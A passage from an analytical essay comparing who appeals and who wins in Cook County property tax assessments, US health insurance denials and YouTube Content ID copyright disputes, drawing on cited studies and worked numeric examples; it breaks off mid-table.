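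Condominium associations often appeal for every unit in a building, so many owners counted as appellants may have done nothing themselves. Condominiums are concentrated in richer areas, but they also help to explain some exceptions, such as Oakland, a mostly Black area of Chicago with a median income below $28,000, where 46% of owners appealed. They cannot explain the whole gap between richer and poorer areas. In one tract in North Center, a rich and mostly white area, more than 60% of owners appealed, but only 21.6% of the homes were condominiums. Even if every condominium there was under appeal, about half of the other homes were too. In a tract in Gage Park, a poorer Latino area, 5.2% of owners appealed, condominiums included.

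Businesses appealed 64% of their valuations, compared with 27% for homeowners. The difference was proportionally larger for repeat appeals, with about 47% of business properties under appeal in all three years, compared with 11% of homes. About 20% of business properties and 51% of homes were never under appeal. This fits the first part of Galanter's hypothesis, that repeat players use the system more. It also reflects the higher stakes for businesses, since a typical business property is worth much more than a house.

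### What one owner's reduction does to other bills

In insurance, one patient's successful appeal does not directly take care away from another. Property tax in Illinois is different. Each local body, such as a school district, decides how much money it needs (its levy) and divides this among owners in proportion to their property's taxable value:

bill = levy × value of the property / total value of all property

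Take a district with a levy of $12,000 and only two houses, A and B, with market values of $200,000 and $400,000.

| Situation | Valuation of A | Valuation of B | Bill for A | Bill for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both valuations are correct | $200,000 | $400,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Only B wins a 10% reduction | $200,000 | $360,000 | $4,286 | $7,714 |
| Both win a 10% reduction | $180,000 | $360,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
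| The assessor sets B 10% too high | $200,000 | $440,000 | $3,750 | $8,250 |

If only B wins a reduction, A's bill rises by $286, or 7.1%, although nothing about A has changed. A's owner receives no notice of B's appeal and cannot see its effect in A's valuation. If both owners win the same percentage reduction, neither gains anything from the work of appealing.

In the last row, B starts out 10% too high and its owner wins a reduction to the correct value. A's bill then rises from $3,750 to $4,000, which is fair because A's owner had been paying too little. A shift of tax onto people who did not appeal is therefore not enough to show that appeals in Cook County went wrong.

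To estimate the shift in Cook County, the Treasurer's researchers added back all the value that owners had removed on appeal, calculated the tax rates that would have raised the same levies, and compared the resulting bills with those after appeals. Over three years, appeals cut business taxes by about $3.3 billion. About $1.9 billion of this shifted to homeowners, whose bills were 6.9% higher than they would have been without any appeals. The other $1.4 billion came out of the revenue of special development districts and did not raise anyone else's bill. These districts keep the tax on any growth in value within their borders, so they collect less when values there fall.

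Appeals raised bills by an average of 4.3% even for homeowners who filed them, compared with 8.4% for homeowners who did not. For many who filed, an appeal limited the increase caused by other people's appeals. Bills fell by 15.6% for businesses that appealed and rose by 8.0% for those that did not.

The appeal gap between homeowners is only one reason poorer areas fared worse. Even among homeowners who did not appeal, bills rose by 11.1% in the poorest areas and 7.3% in the richest. This is partly because businesses make up 49% of the tax base in the poorest areas and 37% in the richest, so homeowners in poorer areas are more exposed when businesses win appeals. In Northlake, a mostly Latino suburb where businesses hold 68% of the taxable value, bills rose by almost 30% after a few large reductions, some of them for data centres. More appeals by Northlake's homeowners would have redistributed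 this increase among them and shifted some of it back to businesses, but could not have reversed most of it.

### Comparing neighbours

The Treasurer's figures are for whole census tracts. A majority-Black tract also has white homeowners, and the figures cannot show which residents appealed. Avenancio-León and Howard dealt with this by identifying the race or ethnicity of individual owners from mortgage records that US lenders must disclose.

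Their main study, which covers valuations nationwide, compared homes taxed by exactly the same set of bodies. Assessment ratios were 12.7% higher for Black homeowners than for white ones, and 9.8% higher for Black and Hispanic homeowners taken together. That costs the typical family an extra $300–$390 a year. Just over half of the gap arises between neighbourhoods, because valuations don't adjust enough for location. The rest is between owners in the same block group, a census area of about 1,200 people. This was surprising, because assessors who use models to value homes rarely know who owns them.

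Appeals are one way in which owners on the same street could end up with different ratios. Avenancio-León and Howard tested this with records of appeals to the Cook County assessor from 2002 to 2015, comparing owners within the same block group and year. They found three separate gaps between Black and white homeowners:

- **Filing:** owners appealed 14.6% of valuations on average, and the rate for Black owners was 1.1 percentage points lower.
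- **Winning:** 67.4% of appeals succeeded on average, and the rate for Black owners was 2.2 points lower.
- **Size of the reduction:** a successful appeal took 12.0% off the value on average, and 0.48 points less for Black owners.

The results were similar when Hispanic owners were included. The gaps are individually small, but they compound. At the average rates, appeals reduce an owner's valuation by an expected 1.18% a year (0.146 × 0.674 × 0.12). With all three gaps, the reduction falls to about 1.01%. The difference of 0.17 points is close to the 0.20 points that Avenancio-León and Howard measured directly. The gap in filing accounts for about half of the difference, a much smaller share than in the comparison of rich and poor areas.

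They also roughly estimated the long-run effect. Homeowners in the county stay for about 14 years, and 14 annual gaps of 0.20 points add up to 2.8 points, or about half of the difference in assessment ratios between neighbours. This is probably too high, because it treats each year's gap as permanent, whereas a reduction in Cook County normally lasts only until the next reassessment. If the assessor then starts again from a model, the gap has at most three years to build up.

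The filing gap between neighbours is also far smaller than the gap of about 25 points between majority-white and majority-Black tracts. The two figures come from different years, and the second includes appeals to the Board of Review. Even so, the contrast suggests that most of the racial gap in filing has to do with things neighbours share, such as house prices, condominium associations, or lawyers who look for clients only in some areas. The mortgage records don't include owners' education or first language, so Avenancio-León and Howard could not explain the smaller gap between neighbours on the same block.

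### Other counties and large landlords

In North Carolina, owners of more valuable homes also appealed more often, but the gap in results was less consistent. *Mecklenburg County Property Tax Appeals* (McLaughlin, 2022) covers a 2019 revaluation of about 321,000 homes in the county that includes Charlotte. Owners there can ask the tax office for an informal review by phone or email, and can also appeal formally to a county board. Among owners of the most valuable fifth of homes, 11.7% asked for an informal review and 3.2% appealed formally, compared with 4.1% and 1.7% among owners of the least valuable fifth.

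Informal reviews also reduced valuations more for expensive homes, by an average of 6.9% in the top fifth of cases by value and 2.5% in the bottom fifth. Before the board, the average reductions were about the same, at 7.1% and 7.7%. McLaughlin's earlier analysis of Durham County, *Analyzing Property Tax Appeals for Systemic Bias*, gave similar results for formal appeals. In 2019, owners of high-value homes appealed four times as often as owners of low-value ones (11.2% against 2.8%), but the size of the reductions did not depend consistently on the home's value or the neighbourhood's racial make-up.

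McLaughlin takes the board's even results as evidence against bias, because its members meet the appellants in person and could have treated them differently. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because owners of cheap homes may appeal only when the valuation is badly wrong. Their cases should then be stronger than average and earn larger reductions, so equal results could mean the board treated them worse. The gap in informal reviews is equally hard to interpret. Owners of expensive homes may present better evidence, or their homes may be harder to value, which would make large errors more common. McLaughlin compared values before and after the appeals but did not examine the arguments made in them.

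Landlords with many properties are the clearest example of repeat appellants in housing. *Constructing Public Rent* (McCanless, 2025) reports that in Memphis between 2021 and 2023, institutional investors in rental houses appealed 12.5% of the time, other investors 4.3% and homeowners 2.2%. McCanless argues that institutional investors treat appeals as a routine financial strategy. The low start-up costs that Galanter attributed to repeat players would also produce this pattern.

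Frequent filing does not prove that these landlords win more than they should, but their assessment ratios offer better evidence. Xiao (2024), in *Real Estate Investors and Property Taxation*, found that owners of more than 100 homes had assessment ratios 3.0–4.7% lower than owner-occupiers in the same areas, which saved them an estimated $66–$104 million a year nationwide. Appeal records from Cook County and Florida suggest that the discount arises because large investors appeal more often and get better results when they succeed. If appeals had only corrected overvaluations, the investors' ratios should have ended up level with their neighbours' or higher, unless they started out lower or many neighbours were overvalued and never appealed. The second possibility is quite likely, given how few homeowners file.

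### Lawyers, weak cases and lower first valuations

Some evidence suggests that owners with more resources are not always more likely to win. A 2010 study of Chicago homeowners by Rachel Weber and Daniel McMillen found that hiring a lawyer did not make a reduction more likely, according to a University of Illinois at Chicago press release. Homeowners who appealed tended to have newer, larger homes whose valuations had risen steeply, while those who won tended to have smaller, older homes in areas where prices had grown more slowly. As the number of appeals rose over a decade, the success rate fell. Weber concluded that reviewers do not just give in to whoever complains the most.

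The Treasurer's figures also show no advantage for owners with lawyers. From 2021 to 2023, 44.9% of homeowners who filed for themselves won, compared with 37.7% of those who used a lawyer or tax representative. This does not show that lawyers are useless or harmful, because the two groups' cases may differ. Weber and McMillen suggested that lawyers "go fishing" for clients, many of whom have weak cases, and an owner with an obvious error in the records may see no need to hire one. The counting method also affects the comparison. Condominium associations almost always use a representative, and the researchers counted every unit separately, so one lost appeal for a building of 300 flats adds 300 losses to the lawyers' record. A fair test would compare similar cases with and without a lawyer.

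Owners in richer areas win more often even when they file for themselves, so access to representatives does not explain the difference. Among owners who filed for themselves, 50.9% succeeded in the richest areas and 40.6% in the poorest. The gap was smaller among owners with representatives, at 42.7% against 37.3%.

Better valuations probably also explain part of the very large appeal gap in Chicago in 2021. Between the 2018 and 2021 reassessments, appeal rates fell by half or more in at least ten mostly Black areas of the city. The Treasurer's Office thinks this is probably because the assessor had lowered the initial valuations in several of them to make the system less regressive, so owners had less to complain about. Owners whose valuations are already right lose nothing by not appealing, except that other people's reductions raise their share of the tax. The 2021 gap is therefore a poor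 measure of how many people in these areas missed out on a deserved reduction. But better valuations cannot explain the whole gap, since poorer areas had already appealed less for decades, including when their homes were more heavily overvalued.

### Whether appeals made valuations more accurate

The Treasurer's Office did not test the accuracy of valuations before or after appeals, so its $1.9 billion is a measure of how much tax moved and not of how much moved wrongly. For businesses, the best evidence comes from an independent analysis that the Cook County president's office commissioned in 2024, which the Cook County Treasurer's Office summarises. The results differed by region:

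| Region | Business values set by the assessor | Business values after Board of Review appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Too high overall | About right overall, but too low for the most valuable properties |
| Northern suburbs | Too low | Too low |
| Southern suburbs | About right | Too low |

In Chicago, appeals corrected an error in the overall level of business valuations. They made homeowners' bills in the city 16.4% higher in 2021, but without them businesses would have paid more than their share. In the southern suburbs, appeals created an error where there had been none. The analysis also found that neither the assessor's appeals nor the board's brought the assessment ratios of similar business properties closer together, so an appeal system can get the total right and still distribute it badly among individual owners.

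One cause was a failure to share information. Owners who appealed to the Board of Review gave it data on their income and expenses, which are essential for valuing commercial property. The assessor had far less of this data and had never formally asked the board for its records. Some reductions may therefore reflect better evidence rather than a more lenient reviewer. But when the assessor's staff examined 60 private appraisals that businesses had submitted in appeals, they found that most put the value too low. The sample is small and the assessor is a party to the dispute, but owners who pay for an appraisal do have a reason to prefer a low one.

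For Cook County as a whole, Avenancio-León and Howard cite a 2013 study by McMillen, which found that appeals brought assessment ratios closer to the official target but also made them more regressive. Both can happen at once, as in a hypothetical county with equal numbers of expensive and cheap homes and a target ratio of 100%. Half of the expensive homes have a ratio of 90% and half 110%, while half of the cheap homes have a ratio of 100% and half 120%. Only the owners of expensive homes at 110% appeal, and they win a reduction to 100%. The average distance from the target falls from 10 points to 7.5, so valuations become more accurate. But the average ratio falls from 100% to 95% for expensive homes and stays at 110% for cheap ones, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 15.

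McMillen found that this happened largely because few appeals came from the properties with the highest ratios. Property owners with the strongest cases may be among the least likely to appeal, whereas wrong insurance denials probably attract more appeals than correct ones.

Appeals can also make a valuation less accurate, by lowering one that was already too low. A 2017 Chicago Tribune investigation with University of Chicago researchers found that wealthier homeowners in Cook County appealed more and won larger reductions, even though their homes were more likely to have been undervalued already. The same concern applies to Durham County, where about 80% of appeals led to a reduction. In the national data that McLaughlin quotes, the county's most expensive homes were valued at 89% of market value and its cheapest at 111%. Unless the expensive homes under appeal were unlike the rest, many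 of the reductions took them further below market value, contrary to McLaughlin's inference that people who appeal end up closer to it.

Researchers could settle much of this with sale prices. For homes that sell soon after an appeal, they can compare the price with the valuation before and after the reduction, separately for rich and poor areas. Cook County publishes both bodies' appeal decisions, with the values before and after, so the test does not require collecting new case files.

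Changes to initial valuations have helped homeowners who never appealed. The University of Chicago's Center for Municipal Finance found that in 2023 Cook County still valued cheaper homes at a higher percentage of their price than expensive ones, but that the gap was far smaller than before 2018. It narrowed after a newly elected assessor replaced the old valuation methods. Over the same period, however, appeals raised bills by almost twice as much in the poorest areas as in the richest.

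## Who appeals health insurance denials and who wins

Health insurance differs from property tax in who appeals. A clinic's billing office may contest a denial without the patient knowing, so many figures on "patients who appeal" also include appeals by clinics and hospitals.

### Two kinds of denial and where software enters

Insurers can refuse to pay before or after care. If an insurer refuses prior authorization, the patient may get no care at all. A claim denial comes after care, when the provider (a doctor, clinic or hospital) has sent a bill listing each service by a standard code and the insurer declines to pay some or all of it. The provider can then accept the loss, correct and resubmit the claim, or appeal (League, Shepard and Wagner, 2026, *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions*). Some providers bill the patient instead.

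Either the patient or the provider may appeal a refused prior authorization, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). For denied claims, much of the contesting is done by billing offices, which fix a code and resubmit the claim. This is an appeal in the broad sense, since the office is asking the insurer to change its decision, but insurers' appeal statistics usually leave it out.

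Both prior authorization and claim decisions can involve software. In 2025 insurers typically answered prior authorization requests within about a day, which KFF thinks is probably due at least partly to AI and electronic systems. The US government has also been testing AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states since January 2026. The health economist Alex Hoagland, interviewed in Think Global Health's *Claim Denied*, described insurers using machine-learning software instead of having physicians review each claim. Providers automate their billing too, and *Health Insurance Claim Denials* (Horný and Hoagland, 2026) points out that this may introduce errors that lead to denials.

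Public data do not show how many denials are made by software. Medicare Advantage insurers must report their requests, denials, appeals and outcomes, but the required figures KFF describes do not include whether a person or a program made the decision. Even a full count would depend on how regulators classified cases in which an employee approves a program's recommendation to deny.

Indirect evidence suggests that simple automation is common. League and colleagues studied Massachusetts claims from 2013 to 2020 and found that 28% of denied items were for procedures that the insurer refused more than 80% of the time. Refusals this uniform look more like a fixed rule applied to a billing code, which needs no AI, than a judgement about a patient. The overall denial rate stayed at about 13–15% throughout, but the data end too early to show the effect of newer tools. Horný and Hoagland argue that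 automation makes it much cheaper for an insurer to issue a denial that it later reverses, which could encourage more denials in borderline cases, but they have not measured this effect.

### From 4.1 million denials to 380,000 reversals

The fullest counts come from insurers' reports to the government. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests to approve care in advance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for care already received under plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace created under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

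| 2024 | Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | ACA marketplace, in-network claims |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or claims | 52.8 million | 451 million |
| Denied | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 85 million (19%) |
| Appealed to the insurer | about 470,000 (11.5%) | at least 262,982 (0.3%) |
| Overturned | about 380,000 (80.7% of appeals) | about 90,000–97,000 (34–37% of appeals) |
| Never appealed | about 3.6 million | about 84.7 million |

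The marketplace overturn rate is a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, whereas its printed counts give 63%.

The 380,000 reversals in Medicare Advantage include partial reversals, and they count decisions rather than people, since one patient can receive several denials. Under the limits used earlier for skilled nursing, anywhere from 9% to 98% of all these denials could have been wrong.

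The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage has risen from 7.5% in 2019, while the overturn rate has stayed above 80%. The overturn rate should have fallen if the additional appeals were much weaker, so there is no sign yet that appellants are running out of cases they can win.

Appeal rates also differ greatly between insurers, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser overturned 51% of appealed denials, so it reversed fewer than 1 in 100 of all its denials. It generally operates its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group. These figures could mean that its doctors know what it will approve and rarely have grounds to appeal, or that they are reluctant to challenge an organisation they work with so closely.

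The marketplace appeal rate of 0.3% is not directly comparable. If a provider resubmits a denied claim and the insurer pays it, the insurer no longer reports it as denied, so the figures omit a common type of successful challenge. The 85 million denials also include many that nobody would want to appeal, such as duplicate bills. Of the reasons that insurers recorded, 25% were administrative problems, only 5% were judgements that care was medically unnecessary, and 36% were "other".

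Surveys produce much higher appeal rates. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* draws on interviews with 4,589 privately insured adults in 2025. About one in five said an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year, and about half of those had challenged the refusal. People probably remember the denials that mattered to them and forget, or never learn of, the small ones. They may also count a phone call as a challenge. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance said they had filed a *formal* appeal.

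### Income, race and education

Insurers' totals do not show who the patients were. A 2025 study in Health Affairs by Michal Horný, Olivia Yu and Alex Hoagland partly fills this gap. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, they examined 51,299 denied claims from 2017–2019 for US adults with private insurance and could link most of the claims to demographic information. The claims were for preventive care, which should usually be free to patients, and for "shoppable" services, which patients can plan in advance.

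Patients or providers contested only about 25% of the denials studied, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025). They were least likely to contest a denial when the patient's household income was below $50,000. Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* reports that insurers reversed 48% of contested denials for this group, compared with 52% for households with incomes above $100,000. A reversal saved the patient $136 on average, or about 40% of the cost.

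The 4-point difference in success is small, and much of the inequality arises earlier, when insurers deny claims. In a study of preventive care by the same researchers, low-income patients were 43% more likely than high-income patients to receive a denial. Suppose high-income patients receive 100 denials and an equally large group of low-income patients receives 143. If each group contests a quarter of its denials and wins 52% and 48% of those appeals, respectively, about 87 and 126 denials remain. The low-income group then has 45% more denials, so equal rates of appeal barely change the gap. If high-income patients instead contested 30% of their denials and low-income patients 20%, the gap would grow to 53%.

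Horný, Yu and Hoagland found no association between patients' education and whether their denials were contested or reversed. This is some evidence against the idea that people fail to appeal mainly because they do not understand the rules. Horný suspects that time matters more, since lower-paid workers often cannot spend hours on the phone during the working day.

Patients from historically marginalised racial and ethnic groups were generally less likely than white patients to contest a denial. When they or their providers did contest one, they won more often than white patients, but Black and Hispanic patients saved less on average. The researchers, quoted by UMass Amherst, suggest two possible explanations. Minority patients may face more barriers to contesting a denial, such as under-resourced providers or bias, and some may have chosen to contest only denials that were "unequivocally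 wrong".

Barriers can explain why minority patients contest less, but they explain the higher success rate only if they discourage weak cases more than strong ones. Contesting only clear mistakes would have this effect, so the two explanations work better together. Both would raise k, the ratio of how often people contest wrong denials to how often they contest right ones. Barriers explain the smaller savings less well. If contesting takes more effort, people should give up on small bills first, which would make the average saving larger. The savings could still be smaller if minority patients' bills were lower to begin with.

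Minority patients may also have a higher success rate because a larger share of their denials are wrong, even if they are no more selective. For example, with k equal to 2 for everyone, the success rate would rise from 57% to 67% if the share of wrong denials rose from 40% to 50%. The earlier study by Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024), *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, provides some support for this. It found that minority patients received more denials, and it linked differences in denial rates partly to billing errors, such as a missing code, which a provider can often fix by resubmitting the claim.

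Comparing denials issued for the same reason would help to separate these explanations. If minority patients still won more often among denials for a missing code, greater selectivity would be a more likely explanation. But the claims data do not show who contested each denial, so the patients may not have been the ones choosing which denials to contest.

### When the clinic is the appellant

Horný told UMass Amherst that the team had first assumed that patients contest denials, and later realised that providers might often do it. Providers have good reason to, since it is much easier to collect from one large insurer than small sums from many patients. Some providers are better equipped to contest denials than others. In NEPM's *Low-income patients more likely to have health claims denied, research finds* (2025), Horný contrasts hospitals that have a large billing team with practices where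 one overwhelmed person does all the billing and makes mistakes.

When some clinics appeal denials more often than others, the result can look like a difference between richer and poorer patients. Suppose that one clinic contests 40% of its denials and another contests 10%, regardless of the patient's income. If three-quarters of richer patients and one-quarter of poorer patients go to the first clinic, and the rest go to the second, the clinics will contest 32.5% of richer patients' denials and 17.5% of poorer patients'. A simpler appeal form for patients would not reduce this 15-point gap, because the clinics file the appeals.

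The most direct evidence on providers comes from *Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026). It compares "safety-net" providers with others, using 234 million claims from 2019 worth $34 billion at Medicare's prices. It defines safety-net clinicians as the fifth with the largest share of claims for patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Safety-net hospitals are the fifth that scored highest on a standard measure of how many Medicaid patients a hospital treats. The percentages below are shares of spending, so expensive claims count for more.

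| Type of claim | Provider | Denied at first | Share of those denials later paid | Denied in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' services | Safety-net | 13.6% | 46.2% | 7.3% |
| Clinicians' services | Other | 9.2% | 51.3% | 4.5% |
| Hospital inpatient | Safety-net | 18.3% | 64.0% | 6.6% |
| Hospital inpatient | Other | 14.7% | 70.7% | 4.3% |
| Hospital outpatient | Safety-net | 13.3% | 57.8% | 5.6% |
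| Hospital outpatient | Other | 12.9% | 50.9% | 6.3% |

For clinicians' services, safety-net providers had a final denial rate of 7.3% of billing, 2.8 percentage points higher than other providers. If they had reversed the same share of denials as other providers, the rate would have been 6.6%, so their lower reversal rate explains only about a quarter of the gap. For inpatient care, it explains about half. The rest of the gap in both cases arose because insurers initially denied more of the safety-net providers' claims.

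Weinreb and Landon suggest several reasons for these differences. Safety-net providers may have fewer billing staff, or less power to negotiate deadlines and coverage rules with insurers. Their patients move in and out of Medicaid more often, which leaves insurance records out of date. They may also deliver more care that insurers are right to refuse. The data do not include reasons for denials, so Weinreb and Landon could not test these possibilities. The differences mostly persisted after they adjusted for the mix of insurance types.

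The outpatient results suggest that staffing is not the whole explanation, because safety-net hospitals recovered a larger share of their outpatient denials than other hospitals did. Weinreb and Landon used the same definition of a safety-net hospital for inpatient and outpatient care, so a general shortage of billing staff should have lowered recovery rates for both.

Experience seems to help providers avoid denials. League and colleagues found that the more claims a provider sends to an insurer, the smaller the share the insurer denies. The denial rate also rose by about 5 percentage points when patients changed insurers, partly because providers billed the old one. These findings are consistent with Galanter's account of repeat players, although larger providers may differ in other ways. They also suggest that some of repeat players' advantage comes from knowing how to avoid disputes,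 which a comparison of appeal outcomes would miss.

Patients often benefit when a provider appeals for them, especially when the provider caused the problem. *Addressing Financial Barriers to Health Care Among People Who are Low-Income*, an account of an advocacy service in New York City, describes a patient whose insurer refused to cover a special prosthetic for knee surgery. An advocate discovered that the provider had used the wrong billing code and helped the provider resubmit the request, and the patient got the surgery. The patient could hardly have found this error in a letter from the insurer.

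But a provider's interests differ from a patient's. Weinreb and Landon cite a study in which appealing cost roughly half of the denied revenue. A clinic that considers only its own finances will drop a claim when it expects to recover less than it would spend pursuing it, even if the patient then gets a bill they cannot afford. Hoagland, Yu and Horný found that more than two-thirds of denied preventive-care claims, which tend to be small, were never resubmitted by physicians, but about half or more of the denied spending in Weinreb and Landon's data was eventually paid. The samples differ, but the results are consistent with providers concentrating on larger bills.

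### What patients expect from an appeal

Surveys are better than claims data for studying patients' own decisions. *Rationing by Inconvenience* (Yaver, 2024) draws on a survey of 1,340 US adults and interviews with 110 patients, physicians and former insurance executives. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, Yaver reports that 36% of respondents had experienced a denial. The likelihood of appealing was 3 percentage points lower for each $25,000 less in household income, so someone with a household income of $25,000 was 9 points less likely to appeal than someone with $100,000.

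Just over half of those who appealed won. Many people underestimated how often appeals succeed, and those who did were less likely to appeal. The survey does not show that pessimism caused people not to appeal, since someone who has already decided against it may justify the decision by saying that appeals rarely work. If pessimism does deter people, printing the overturn rate on the denial letter could be a cheap remedy.

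A general overturn rate could also mislead patients because success varies by type of plan. In Medicare Advantage, 81% of appeals succeed, while about two-thirds of appeals in marketplace plans fail. A rate for the patient's own insurer and reason for denial would be more useful, but KFF notes that insurers do not have to publish appeal outcomes by service or reason.

Yaver's sample is also fairly small for comparing groups, since about 480 respondents had had a denial and only some of them appealed. Yaver found that Black patients on Medicaid were significantly less likely to win, whereas Horný, Yu and Hoagland found higher success rates among minority patients. Both results could be right, because Yaver's concerns Medicaid and relies on people's recollections, while Horný, Yu and Hoagland used private insurance claims. Neither study supports a general claim that minority patients win more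 or less often.

The Commonwealth Fund asked people why they had not appealed. Many thought it would make no difference, and others doubted that they had a right to appeal or did not know whom to contact. In its focus groups, fear of debt also kept some people from appealing. One participant, Oscar, paid for denied lab tests without contesting the bill because he was busy and worried about his credit record. In an insurer's data, he would look the same as someone who agreed with the denial.

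### Independent reviews in New York

New York publishes the results of external reviews, which follow a failed internal appeal, and names the insurers. In a research letter published by JAMA Internal Medicine in April 2026, Rahim and colleagues analysed 51,394 cases closed between May 2019 and December 2025. Reviewers overturned 46.7% of the denials, in whole or in part, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. The annual overturn rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, Healthcare Dive reported.

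The overturn rate was 78.4% for home healthcare and more than half for surgery, dental work and prescription drugs, but as low as 30% in some categories. It was about 61% for mental health and for substance abuse treatment, and 45% for cancer. Among insurers, it ranged from about 36% at MetroPlus to 85% at Centers Plan for Healthy Living. The type of care also affects the comparison between insurers, because an insurer whose members need a lot of home care will tend to have a higher overturn rate even if it handles each type of case no worse than its competitors.

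In one respect, these figures are stronger evidence of insurers' mistakes than internal overturn rates are. The insurers had already had a chance to correct obvious errors, and an independent reviewer does not save money or trouble by overturning a denial. But Rahim and colleagues assumed that each reversal was correct. Joseph Dov Bruch, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the reviewers may have seen information the insurer had not.

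The increase in the overturn rate since 2019 is hard to interpret. The number of appeals also rose, and if the additional cases had been weaker, the rate should have fallen, as it did for property tax appeals in Chicago. Insurers may have issued more bad denials, reviewers may have become more lenient, or appellants may have presented better evidence, perhaps with AI-written letters.

A change in the mix of cases could also have contributed to the increase. Home healthcare made up about 13% of all cases, and without it the overall overturn rate would have been about 42%. If home care's share grew, the overall rate would have risen even if reviewers treated each type of case as before. But this cannot explain the whole increase, because the overall rate was 38% in 2019, and it could not have been below 42% if the overturn rates for home care and for everything else had stayed constant.

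The New York data cannot show how many of the state's denials were wrong, because so few reach an independent reviewer. People's Action (2025), an advocacy group, puts claim denials in New York at more than 59 million a year. External appeals averaged about 7,900 a year, or roughly one for every 7,500 denials. Most of those denials would not have qualified for external review, which federal rules limit to disputes over medical necessity. If 5% of New York's denials were over medical necessity, as in the federal marketplace, there would still have been only about one external appeal for every 375 eligible denials.

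A study by Grace Lin and coauthors covers 51,236 independent reviews in New York, California, Washington and Oregon from 2019 to 2023. The overall overturn rate was 46%, according to the Becker's article *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. New York supplied 33,259 of the cases, so the two studies largely count the same decisions and don't independently confirm each other. Overturn rates also varied significantly between the four states, which is a reason not to treat New York's as a national figure.

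### Harm that winning does not undo

Appeal statistics count a late win as a success, even though a patient cannot get back months without treatment the way a homeowner can get back overpaid tax. Yaver describes Jessica, a patient in her late 20s with a severe immune deficiency, whose insurer refused to approve antibody treatment because she had not yet had a sufficiently life-threatening infection. Her appeal took several months, during which she needed about a dozen courses of antibiotics. She also had to ask her US senator for help getting the treatment covered.

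In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 41% of people with a prior authorization denial said it had delayed care, and 28% said a health problem had got worse because of it. Among those who challenged a denial and received a decision, nearly 80% had waited at least two weeks. Of all those who challenged one, 30% got the care their doctor had recommended, and another quarter got approval for a different type of care. Yaver found that about half of patients put off care after a denial. Among those who postponed care and eventually won their appeal, 45% said their condition had worsened.

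These figures probably overstate the harm caused by denials, because some of the patients would have got worse anyway, and the surveys have no comparison group of similar patients whose insurers approved the same care immediately. Some of the delayed treatments may also have been unnecessary, in which case waiting did little harm. Horný and Hoagland say it is still unclear whether claim denials harm health as much as other costs that insurance leaves patients to pay.

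Claim denials come after care, so their most direct harm is financial. League and colleagues conclude that providers bear most of the cost and patients relatively little. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, however, 43% of people who reported a claim denial said it had led to medical debt they were still paying off. Both can be true if providers absorb most denials without patients noticing, and people mainly remember the ones that cost them money. Some people in the focus groups said providers had threatened to send their bills to debt collectors while the insurer was still considering the appeal. Others had since avoided seeing a doctor because they feared another denial.

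Research described in UChicago News' *When insurance companies haggle over Medicaid costs, patients pay price* found that billing disputes cost doctors revenue and dissuade many from seeing Medicaid patients. Someone on Medicaid may therefore struggle to find a doctor because of denials in other people's cases, with no decision of their own to appeal.

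## Who disputes copyright claims and content moderation decisions

Online platforms make billions of automated decisions, and very few users contest them, even though they can often do so from the same screen that notifies them. YouTube's copyright system is one of the better documented examples. Unusually, the party that made a claim is the first to judge any dispute about it.

### From a match to a lawsuit

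Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted music and video in uploads. Approved rightsholders, such as record labels and film studios, supply reference files. As YouTube explains in its copyright transparency report, software turns each file into a digital "fingerprint", scans uploads for matches and automatically places a claim on any it finds. The rightsholder chooses in advance whether a claim blocks the video, diverts its advertising income or only tracks its audience.

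An uploader who objects can go through up to four stages:

1. The uploader disputes the claim and gives a reason, such as a licence, a mistaken match or fair use (a US exception that allows some unlicensed copying, for example in a review). The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or request the video's removal, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. If the claimant does nothing, the claim lapses.
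2. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to respond, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. The claimant cannot reinstate the claim again, and must release it, let it lapse or file a formal copyright removal request.
3. A valid removal request takes the video down and puts a "copyright strike" on the channel. Uploaders who collect strikes can lose their account. The claimant may schedule the removal for a week later, which gives the uploader time to cancel the appeal or delete the video and so avoid the strike.
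4. The uploader can respond to a removal with a counter-notification, a legal request to restore the video. If YouTube accepts it, the claimant has 10 business days to show that they have started legal action. Otherwise the video goes back up.

Uploaders of blocked videos can sometimes skip the dispute stage and appeal directly. YouTube lets the claimant decide both disputes and appeals because, it says, it cannot know who holds a licence or decide what counts as fair use. No independent party rules on the merits unless the claimant takes legal action.

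Delay harms an uploader who wins a dispute less than it harms a patient waiting for treatment. YouTube holds the advertising income during the dispute and pays it to whoever wins. But a blocked video gets no views during that time.

### Few disputes, most of them successful

Content ID generated 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, TorrentFreak's summary of YouTube's latest transparency report. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of these claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.4% of the disputes. Only 10,698 claims reached a counter-notification, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

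The claimants are repeat players in Galanter's sense. That year, 4,454 rightsholders used the system, each making an average of about 560,000 claims and receiving about 2,900 disputes.

For claims made in the second half of 2023, YouTube published a breakdown that shows where uploaders stop.

| Stage | Number | Share |
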